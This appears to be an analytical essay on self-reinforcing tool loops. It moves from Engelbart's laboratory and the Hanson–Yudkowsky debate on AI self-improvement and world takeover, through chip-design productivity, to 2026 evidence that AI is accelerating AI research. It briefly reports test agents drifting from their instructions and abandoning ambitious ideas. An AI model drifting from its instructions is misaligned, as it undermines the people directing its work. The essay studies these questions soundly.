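Engelbart got his laboratory, and its main product was the oN-Line System, or NLS. In December 1968 he demonstrated it to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw the mouse, on-screen text editing, links between documents, and a video call in which two people worked on the same text. The laboratory's staff used NLS in their own production work, to write its software and keep their records. In *Bootstrapping in your organization and community*, a lecture he gave decades later, Engelbart said that the regenerative part of the plan was working by the late 1960s.

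But the laboratory did not pull ahead of the rest of the computer industry. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and its staff dispersed, several of them to Xerox PARC, where they worked on the Alto and its successors. By 1974 Engelbart had people selling NLS as a service, but he recalled that support for the research disappeared as the system became commercial. According to the profile *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, the industry spent 20 years putting his 1960s ideas into practice but mostly ignored his larger vision.

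In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2002) blamed the way organisations choose what to invest in, calling their criteria short-sighted. He also thought buyers cared too much about whether a system was easy to learn. NLS was not easy to learn, since its users typed commands on five keys with one hand while moving the mouse with the other. In his lecture he drew a curve showing productivity falling when a new system arrives and only later rising above its old level, much as it did with the CASE tools of the 1980s.

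This may explain why outsiders did not buy NLS, but it can't explain why Engelbart's own staff, who had learned the system and used it every day, did not improve it faster and faster.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson brought up Engelbart in November 2008 during a debate about whether an artificial intelligence could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. He asked readers of his blog to imagine UberTool, a company that uses a set of tools to improve one another until it is far ahead of everyone else. He then offered Engelbart's laboratory as the closest real case.

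In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson argued that the laboratory had almost everything such a company could want. Computers were the most powerful invention of the century and unusually good for making better tools. Engelbart understood this years before others, knew roughly what the tools should look like, and had a skilled team. Yet the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools.

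Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. He asked why we should expect a small group of AI minds to outpace the rest of the world if a small team with such a head start could not. In a comment on another post, *Recursion, Magic*, he added that many innovations make further innovation easier, but that the overall rate of growth has very rarely changed.

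Engelbart's laboratory is only one case, and because it lost its funding after about a decade, it can't show what another two decades of compound improvement would have done. But nobody seems to have noticed the laboratory speeding up even while it was funded.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, replied in late November in *Engelbart*. He agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but thought this was weak evidence about AI because Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive".

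He borrowed a number from nuclear physics, *k*, which is how many further fissions each fission sets off on average. For tools, *k* is the size of the next improvement that each improvement makes possible. If the first improvement has size 1 and *k* is less than one, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

When *k* is 0.2, all the later improvements together add only a quarter to the first. When it is 0.9, the total is ten times the first improvement. At one or above, the sum has no limit. (The product of the elasticities around a loop, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate for AI, plays a similar role.)

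One of the two reasons Yudkowsky gave for Engelbart's low *k* was that computers helped with the visible part of thinking but not the hard part. Suppose Engelbart expected on-screen editing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent, because software could not help people think of good arguments. Similarly, a compiler that compiles itself gets faster once, but it gets no better at finding the next improvement.

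The other reason was that the laboratory made very little of what it used. It bought its computers and electricity from other companies, and most advances in computing came from outside. If a team creates 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, then making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a per cent. Yudkowsky imagined a boost of 50 per cent that leads to another of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent. Together they make the team

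1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

times as productive, which is no match for an outside world with a thousand times as many people.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one with 1950s tools, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant gain was in the ability to make further improvements, not in ordinary office work. He was right to separate the two, but neither of them could give a measured figure for the relevant gain. Yudkowsky's figure of a tenfold overestimate was only an illustration. Engelbart had chosen programmers partly because their productivity would be easy to measure, yet neither side cited any measurements of how fast his staff worked with and without NLS.

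Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about what happens when the tool can think. Yudkowsky thought such a tool could take over the hard part of the work, which would remove the main reason for a low *k*. Hanson's point about thousands of small insights might still apply, since even a very clever machine may have to learn many of them from wide use. Engelbart's laboratory can't settle this, because people did all the hard thinking there.

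Yudkowsky also doubted that using computers to make computers could push *k* above one, even for a company that made its own chips and generated its own power. This claim is easier to test. The semiconductor industry is a better test than any one laboratory because it makes far more of what it uses. No one could arrange a billion transistors by hand, so each generation of chips depends on computers built from earlier chips.

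### What did better design methods save?

In the chip industry, better design software helps engineers produce better chips, which can in turn run more demanding software. Most of the available figures are about the first effect.

The best-known estimates come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a regular forecast of what the industry would need to keep improving its chips. ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that designing a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million, and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design methods since 1993.

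Both figures come from a model. The research firm Gartner/Dataquest first estimated how many logic gates one designer could complete in a year, and then how much each new method raised that number:

| Year | New method | Gates per designer per year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | In-house placement and routing | 5,550 | × 1.4 |
| 1995 | Engineers who can take a block through every stage of design | 9,090 | × 1.6 |
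| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | × 4.4 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | × 1.4 |
| 2001 | Integrated design software | 91,000 | × 1.6 |

The chip had three million gates. On the model's assumptions, a designer cost about $460,000 in 2001, counting salary, overheads and software. With the new methods, the design therefore cost roughly

3,000,000 / 91,000 × $460,000 ≈ $15 million,

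and without them

3,000,000 / 4,000 × $460,000 = $345 million.

These are very close to the published figures, so the 23-fold saving is just the assumed 23-fold rise in productivity expressed in dollars. It isn't independent evidence that the methods worked.

The table also shows that software accounts for a fairly small part of the gain. Placement-and-routing software and the integrated software together multiply productivity by about 2.3, while the two kinds of reuse multiply it by about 6.2. Reuse means that a team takes a finished block, such as a memory controller, from an earlier chip or another company. Engineers need software to fit the blocks together and check them, but most of the saving comes from not doing the same work twice, which isn't the feedback loop people usually have in mind.

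Another estimate suggests that designer productivity, the most important number in the model, was very uncertain. A Japanese industry group put output in 1999 at 360,000 gates per designer for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, roughly six and twelve times the Dataquest figure for the same year. The ITRS pointed out that the group's figures would make the saving even larger.

No one would have paid $342 million to design a chip, either. Suppose a chip is worth $60 million to its maker. With the new methods, the company spends $15 million on design and gains $45 million. Without them, it abandons the chip or designs a simpler one, so it loses at most $45 million, far less than the $327 million difference between the two design costs.

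A later version of the model, reported in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (Kahng, Lee and Li, 2016), gave similar results. This version also counted the cost of the chip's software. It estimated that designing a chip for a portable consumer device cost $45.4 million in 2013, and would have cost $1 billion without the advances since 2000. If design methods had stopped improving in 2013, the cost would have reached $3.4 billion by 2028.

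Some people in the industry doubted the data. Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports that several people at a conference said the roadmap's widely copied chart of design costs was based on one design from one company. This is hearsay, and Semico, a consultancy, had its own research to sell. Semico also explained that good data were scarce because companies kept their design costs secret from competitors, who could use them to work out how far a company could cut its prices.

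The most damaging criticism came from Andrew Kahng, the San Diego engineer who had helped lead the roadmap's work on design and later helped test Google's AlphaChip. In *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation*, Kahng (2018) wrote that the model had "in-built optimism". It always assumed that enough new methods would arrive to keep the cost of a design to several tens of millions of dollars for the next 15 years. He wrote that actual costs had "badly diverged" from this projection.

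Part of his explanation is that the tools had become too complicated, so they created new work as well as removing some. A program for placement and routing had well over ten thousand combinations of commands and options. Near the top speed of one test chip, changing the target speed by 10 megahertz could change the area of the finished layout by 6 per cent. Engineers who needed predictable results had to set targets below the best the software could achieve.

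#### Testing old software against new

In a more direct test, Kahng and colleagues ran several releases from between 2010 and 2015 of a leading placement and routing program on the same three small designs.

On an established manufacturing process, the gains were modest. The oldest release took 31 per cent longer to run than the newest, and its layouts had 13 per cent more wire and used 9 per cent more power. But on a newer process with finer features, the two oldest releases could not produce a usable layout of the one design tested, each leaving more than 5,000 violations of the manufacturing rules.

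These designs were too small to represent the whole industry, and the test did not measure how much engineers' time the software saved. Still, it suggests that much of the work on design software goes into keeping it usable as manufacturing changes. A company that kept its 2010 software would have done slightly worse on its old chips and might have been unable to make new ones.

The same test gives some evidence for the second link in the loop. On the established process, the oldest release needed 40 per cent less memory than the newest, so software companies were using some of the extra capacity of new chips to produce better designs.

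### The gap that may never have opened

If design methods had fallen far behind manufacturing, chip makers would have been able to make chips that they could not afford to design. The industry worried about this throughout the 1990s. Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, include a warning from William Spencer of SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers. The complexity of chips was growing by about 60 per cent a year, he said, but designers' productivity was growing by only about 20 per cent. Over ten years, the gap between them would widen by a factor of

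(1.60 / 1.20)¹⁰ ≈ 18.

A company that needed 50 designers for its most complex chip would need about 900 ten years later.

Harry Foster of Mentor Graphics, which sells design software, argued in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013) that this gap never affected the industry. He attributed this to trends in a 2012 survey of how companies check their designs.

Foster also gave a different version of the warning, in which manufacturing capability grew by 40 per cent a year instead of 60. This makes a large difference over a decade. So does the growth of productivity, which the ITRS model put at 32.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2001. The table shows how much the gap would widen in ten years on each combination:

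| Growth of complexity or capacity | Productivity grows 20% a year | Productivity grows 32.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | 18 times | 6.4 times |
| 40% a year | 4.7 times | 1.7 times |

So the gap may never have been close to 18. Transistor count is also a poor measure of design work, because an engineer can design one memory cell and have software repeat it millions of times with hardly any extra effort. Reusing whole blocks has the same effect on a larger scale, and in the ITRS model it was the main reason design teams stayed small.

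The industry may still have felt some effects. In 2001 the ITRS called the cost of design the greatest threat to continued progress, and reported that microprocessor projects had twice as many engineers checking the design as creating it. Foster himself warned that checking was becoming a bigger problem than the original gap. Kahng complained about rising costs five years later. These claims are compatible if chip makers kept releasing more complex chips but paid more and more to design them.

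They may also have got less out of each new manufacturing process. According to Kahng and colleagues, each new generation could fit twice as many transistors into the same area, but from 2007 leading products fitted only 1.6 times as many. Over three generations, density would therefore rise to about 4.1 times the original instead of the possible 8 times. Design had become one of the limits on how fast chips improved.

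### How much research did each doubling take?

Design is only part of the work of improving chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This number matches Spencer's 18 by coincidence. His was a ten-year projection for design alone, while this one is an estimate for 1971 to 2014 that includes research on manufacturing.

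Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers from spending. They added up the research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers, then divided it by the wages of skilled workers to see how many people the money could have hired. The estimate is rough because some of the spending went on things other than density, such as lower power use, but a modest error could not account for an 18-fold rise.

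At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings in that period. The effort per doubling therefore grew by a factor of about

18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15

each time. Put another way, every doubling took roughly 15 per cent more research than the last.

These researchers were using improving computers throughout, so the 18-fold rise happened despite the help that chips gave to the people designing the next ones. Better tools did not make up for the growing difficulty of the work, and companies made up the difference by spending more. Without those tools, though, the rise might have been 50-fold, or progress might have stopped.

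Much of the difficulty was in manufacturing, where design software can do little. Spencer named the two largest costs of making a chip as lithography, which uses light to print patterns on it, and the wiring between transistors. Intel's first factory had cost less than $5 million in 1970, and Spencer expected a new factory to cost about $2 billion in 2000. Engineers can simulate a new lithography machine on a computer, but someone still has to build it, test it and get it to work in a factory.

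### What partial automation can do

A simple formula shows how much the remaining work matters. Suppose a tool takes over a share *f* of a job and does it *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Under Amdahl's law, a tool that does 30 per cent of a job a hundred times as fast cuts the total time from 1 to 0.7 + 0.003, so the whole job goes 1.4 times as fast. If the tool does 90 per cent of the job at that speed, the total time falls to 0.1 + 0.009, and the job goes 9.2 times as fast.

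| Share of the job automated | Tool is 10 times as fast | Tool is 100 times as fast | Tool takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When a tool does only 30 per cent of the job, making it faster helps very little. Even at 90 per cent, there is little to gain if the tool is already a hundred times as fast as a person, because the tenth of the job still done by people takes 92 per cent of the time. Making the tool ten times faster again raises the overall speed only from 9.2 to 9.9 times that of a person working without it. Extending the tool to 95 per cent of the job, without making it any faster, raises the overall speed to 16.8 times.

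FORTRAN had the same limit at General Motors, where it reduced coding effort much more than it reduced the total cost of a job.

The formula assumes that people do the same job as before, one task after another. In practice they often use the saved time to do more, as Univac's engineers did when they compared several designs instead of finishing one sooner. The formula also leaves out bottlenecks, where a little automation can save more time than the formula predicts.

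In most of the historical cases, the tool took over part of the job and then got better at that part. IBM's programs printed cleaner diagrams, and compilers produced faster code. These improvements help, but the formula shows why each one saves less time than the last. To keep getting large gains from its own tools, a producer has to keep using them for new kinds of work. Chip designers did this by automating checking, then layout, then logic generation, although each step took years.

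### When a loop speeds up

A feedback loop can keep growth going without making it any faster. Two things happen whenever chips double in density. The next doubling becomes harder, say by a factor *d*, because engineers have already found the easier improvements. Each researcher also gets better computers and software and becomes more productive, say by a factor *h*. To finish the next doubling in the same time, the industry needs

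*d* / *h*

times as many researchers as before.

If *h* equals *d*, a research staff of constant size can keep doubling density every two years. Better tools still help, because without them each doubling would take longer than the last, but they only keep the pace steady. If *h* is smaller than *d*, progress will slow unless the industry hires more researchers. Progress speeds up without extra staff only if *h* is greater than *d*, meaning that each generation of tools helps researchers by more than the problems get harder.

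Chips were in the second of these situations, with *d*/*h* at about 1.15 on Bloom and colleagues' figures. We can't work out from this ratio alone how much the tools helped. If each doubling made the next one 20 per cent harder, the tools made researchers only 4 per cent more productive each time. If each doubling made the next one 50 per cent harder, the tools made researchers 30 per cent more productive. In either case, chipmakers' use of their own tools was not enough by itself to keep up the pace, which supports Yudkowsky's doubt about using computers to make computers.

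The industry kept up anyway because it could afford to hire. Spencer reported that chip sales had grown by more than 30 per cent a year in the early 1990s, and expected about 20 per cent a year after that. Better chips brought in more money, some of which paid for research on the next ones. This is also a feedback loop, but it runs through customers and would have worked even if chip makers had never used a computer themselves. It may have done more for Moore's law than chip makers' use of their own products did.

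A few changes could push *h* above *d*. The tools might take over work that people had always done, especially the work that was slowing everything else down. They might also get better at finding improvements, which Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools could not do. Or the producer might make more of its own inputs, so that its gains no longer depended on how fast its suppliers improved.

Suppose that this happens, and that each generation of tools makes researchers 1.5 times as productive while the next doubling is only 1.2 times as hard. With the same staff, each doubling takes 1.2/1.5, or 80 per cent, as long as the one before. If the first takes 24 months, the next takes about 19 and the one after that about 15. The times add up to

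24 / (1 − 0.8) = 120 months,

so an endless series of doublings would fit into ten years.

That can't happen in a real industry, because some steps don't get shorter when researchers become more productive. Suppose that building and testing factory equipment takes 6 of the first 24 months and always takes 6 months, so only the other 18 months shrink. The second doubling then takes about 20 months, the tenth about 8, and later ones approach 6. Progress speeds up for more than a decade and then settles at a steady rate, about four times as fast as when it began.

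## What do the precedents suggest about AI companies?

AI companies meet the conditions for early automation unusually well for writing code, but much less well for running experiments or choosing what to study. The 2026 figures roughly match this. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, while people still direct the research. However, at least one customer has automated about as much of its coding. The feedback looks stronger than in the earlier cases. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

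### Which parts of AI research suit the tool?

In the earlier cases, producers mostly adopted a tool early when it did the job well enough and they could use it without changing much else. Code meets both conditions. Machines can already read it, and programmers can often check it in minutes by running tests. The people who build the models also write code, so they notice when a model writes it badly and don't need someone from another field to explain why.

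AI companies are also young and have less old software to work around. Amazon's old systems slowed its move to AWS, and old code may also limit the gains from AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where these tools raised developers' output by 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022. In older code the gain was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used newer programming languages, so its age may not fully explain the difference.

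Experiments, however, need scarce computing power, which limits how many a team can run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 was for experiments and 10 per cent was for final training runs. Suppose a team's processors can run ten experiments a day, and its researchers have time to write the code for eight. If AI lets them write the code for 80, they can still run only ten. Their output rises by a quarter, unless the AI also helps them choose better experiments.

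Choosing good research directions is hard to automate because the choices are hard to check. Timing a program shows right away whether it is faster, but a research direction may take months to produce results. Small, cheap experiments can also mislead. According to a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms have become 1.5 times as efficient each year in small models and 2.5 times in the largest. Some improvements therefore show their full value only in the largest models, where testing costs the most.

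| Work | What AI needs to do it | How people check it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | The existing code | Tests, often within minutes | FORTRAN |
| Making a program faster | The code and a way to time it | Timing it | IBM's logic synthesis |
| Running experiments | Scarce processors | Results, after hours or weeks | Making and testing chips |
| Choosing what to study | Judgement that people rarely write down | Results, sometimes after months | Deciding what a chip should do |

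AI companies may also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. None of the producers in the earlier cases had a comparable reason to wait.

### Are AI companies ahead of their customers?

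Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D as of August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Humans supervise the work that Claude leads.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. Companies' reports about themselves need outside checks. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, issued in February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

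The rise to 26 per cent doesn't show whether customers lag behind AI companies. The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software and buys its AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. By April 2026 it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program) as written by AI. Anthropic's own figure for May, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, was no higher.

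The two measures differ, since one counts changes and the other counts code. The customer was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on how much its developers could use. Still, those developers did the same kind of work as Anthropic's programmers, and there is no sign that the customer was far behind Anthropic.

An outside count gives a much lower figure for AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations. By the end of the period studied, 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. This is a minimum, because AI help often leaves no trace, and companies may do their most important work in private code.

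AI companies do have one lead, which is that they can use models they have not released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls, staff with the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that with Claude Mythos 5. If these answers are even roughly right, a lead of a few months is valuable. But Microsoft had the same kind of lead with Windows NT before releasing it.

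AI researchers outside Anthropic are also heavy users of its tools. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* summarises an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude in August and September 2026. AI and machine-learning researchers make up 1.2 per cent of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2 per cent of the research sessions in Claude Code. This is partly because Claude Code is a programming tool and they program a lot. The figures suggest that AI researchers adopt AI early wherever they work, just as the sector surveys suggest that computing firms adopt it early.

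### How much of the work does AI do?

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that came to use AI for most of its coding. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

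AI may not have caused all of this. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods put the average effect at about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

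The company also had to change how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The change in review is an example of co-invention, since the company needed it to benefit from the new way of writing code.

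Research requires more than coding. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no model could have seen the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model's predictions are based on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, processors for experiments and $3,000 of model use. The papers' researchers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

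They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing nearly every fault. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors. This fits the rapid progress on more closely defined research tasks. Anthropic reports that in 2024 AI systems could rerun published experiments and get the same results about 20 per cent of the time, and that they had nearly mastered that test fifteen months later.

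The agents' judgement was much worse. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests, and neither fundamentally changed course again. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer never accepted their drafts in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

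Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. A larger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much on improving things a computer can measure. If most of it comes from measurable improvements, agents that can't write a good paper could still do much of the work of improving AI.

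There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Even so, METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR's report concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

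### An earlier attempt to automate network design

AI researchers began trying to automate one of their own design decisions about a decade ago. A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to design others, a method called neural architecture search. It worked in a loop:

1. The designing network proposed an architecture from a menu of possible layers and connections.
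2. A computer trained that architecture to recognise small pictures, then tested it on pictures it had not seen.
3. The designing network used the score to adjust itself, which made designs like the successful ones more likely.

The search tried 12,800 architectures and trained up to 800 at once. Its best design got 3.65 per cent of the test pictures wrong, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the best earlier design of a similar type. Within two years, other researchers had reduced the computation so much that a single processor could finish a search in less than a day.

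Simple baselines then made the results look less impressive. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested random search, which picks designs from the menu by chance and stops training the poor ones early. It did at least as well as a leading search method, ENAS, on both of their tests. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues found in 2020 that several leading methods did no better on average than random choice. The likely reason is that people had put mostly good options on the menu, so they had already done much of the design. (The dispute over Google's AlphaChip turned on a similar comparison with simpler methods.)

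Architecture search produced useful networks. Google used it to find the starting design for EfficientNet, a 2019 family of image-recognition models that needed much less computing than earlier ones of similar accuracy. But people designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. AI researchers automated part of their own production work early, without visibly speeding up the field.

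### Is AI making AI improve faster?

Language models can suggest changes that nobody specified in advance. Google's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. People still have to choose the problem and write the scoring test.

Google reported two measured savings from using AlphaEvolve in its own operations. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines, and the new rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of code for training Gemini, Google's language model, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

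The second result shows how small the automated part was. Code that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1 − 1/1.23, or 19 per cent, less time. If that shortens the whole training run by 1 per cent, the code must have taken up about

1% / 19% ≈ 5%

of it. Even if AlphaEvolve had made this code instantaneous, training would have been only 5 per cent shorter.

The 0.7 per cent saving is worth a lot of money at Google's size, but it is small compared with the growth in computing capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it grows by 0.7 per cent roughly every two days.

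#### Anthropic's pace

Many small savings could still add up, so the pace of a whole company is a better test. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under 2 and described a speedup above 2 as plausible. METR read both versions and, according to KSL, concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

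METR then spent eleven weeks, ending in late October, on its own assessment. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

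This is much stronger evidence of feedback than any of the earlier cases provides, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. The estimate also varies with the choice of data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speed-up is only 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other choices. The index mainly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make later progress look faster.

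The doubling is far smaller than the 12-fold gain in productivity that staff reported. Staff may have overestimated, but the speed-up formula offers another explanation. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole process would go

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

times as fast.

#### Can the loop sustain itself?

A company can double its pace once without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote before METR's assessment came out, asked what it would take for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing. They multiplied three quantities:

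- **The return to research.** Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort also grows about threefold, so they set this at 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms.** Making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the capabilities index, which gives an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale.
- **The effect of better models on research.** This is how much research effort increases, in proportion, for each extra point on the index. It is the least certain of the three, so they left it as an unknown, *x*.

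Progress keeps speeding up if 1 × 6.5 × *x* is greater than 1. That requires *x* to be above 0.15, so each extra point on the index must add more than 15 per cent to research effort.

To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

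4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider even this very likely too high, because the engineers probably overestimated.

Changing one input can reverse the answer. Another estimate in their paper is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. The return to research would then be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. If instead algorithms still improve threefold a year but research effort is growing ninefold, the return is 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 31 per cent. Faster growth in effort is plausible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

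Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some algorithms than with others, which could produce "growth spurts". If a piece of code already uses half of a processor's capacity, for example, AI can at most double its speed. After that, further acceleration has to come from other parts of the work.

### Would a general tool escape the old limits?

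The best reason to expect AI to break with the precedents is that it does general cognitive work. Earlier tools each did one kind of work, but a better language model may improve at coding, analysis and planning at once. It can also help with the changes that automation requires, as it did when it took over code review at the company He and colleagues studied. If AI can also find the next improvement, it removes the limit that Yudkowsky saw in Engelbart's tools.

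METR's findings give this view some support, since METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But one year of faster progress is little evidence to extrapolate from, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were also far better at engineering than at judgement, which shows that skills need not improve together. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that AI could accelerate on easily checked tasks well before it does on others.

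Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue the opposite in Epoch AI's essay on broad automation. Their first argument is that AI companies should earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating R&D. They estimate that R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D.

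This is a good argument about where AI can make the most money, but it doesn't settle which work AI automates first, because an AI company can use a model for its own research and sell the same model to banks. Erdil and Barnett also argue that firms have less reason to automate R&D because most of the benefits go to others. This applies less to an AI company whose research directly improves what it sells, though the company still has to divide its processors between research and paying customers.

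They argued that research takes too many different skills for AI to automate it early. They listed 14 tasks of a medical scientist and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Many of the others, such as preparing tissue samples, have no counterpart in AI research, where most of the work happens on a computer. But AI research requires independence and coherence over a long project, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had trouble with both, misjudging their time and drifting from their instructions.

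Erdil and Barnett's most important objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. The computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on experiments. If so, adding AI researchers would help less and less until the company got more processors. Erdil and Barnett add that earlier automation of programming helped R&D only marginally.

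How soon the shortage of processors would matter depends on how easily researchers can make up for it with better ideas. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and a low value means that one input is a poor replacement for the other. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research. Erdil and Barnett point to a study that put σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In the standard model, unlimited research labour on a fixed stock of processors can multiply output by at most

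*s*^(−σ/(1 − σ)),

where *s* is the weight of computing in research. If labour and computing have equal weight, the limit is 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5 times. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, the limit is about 2.6 times.

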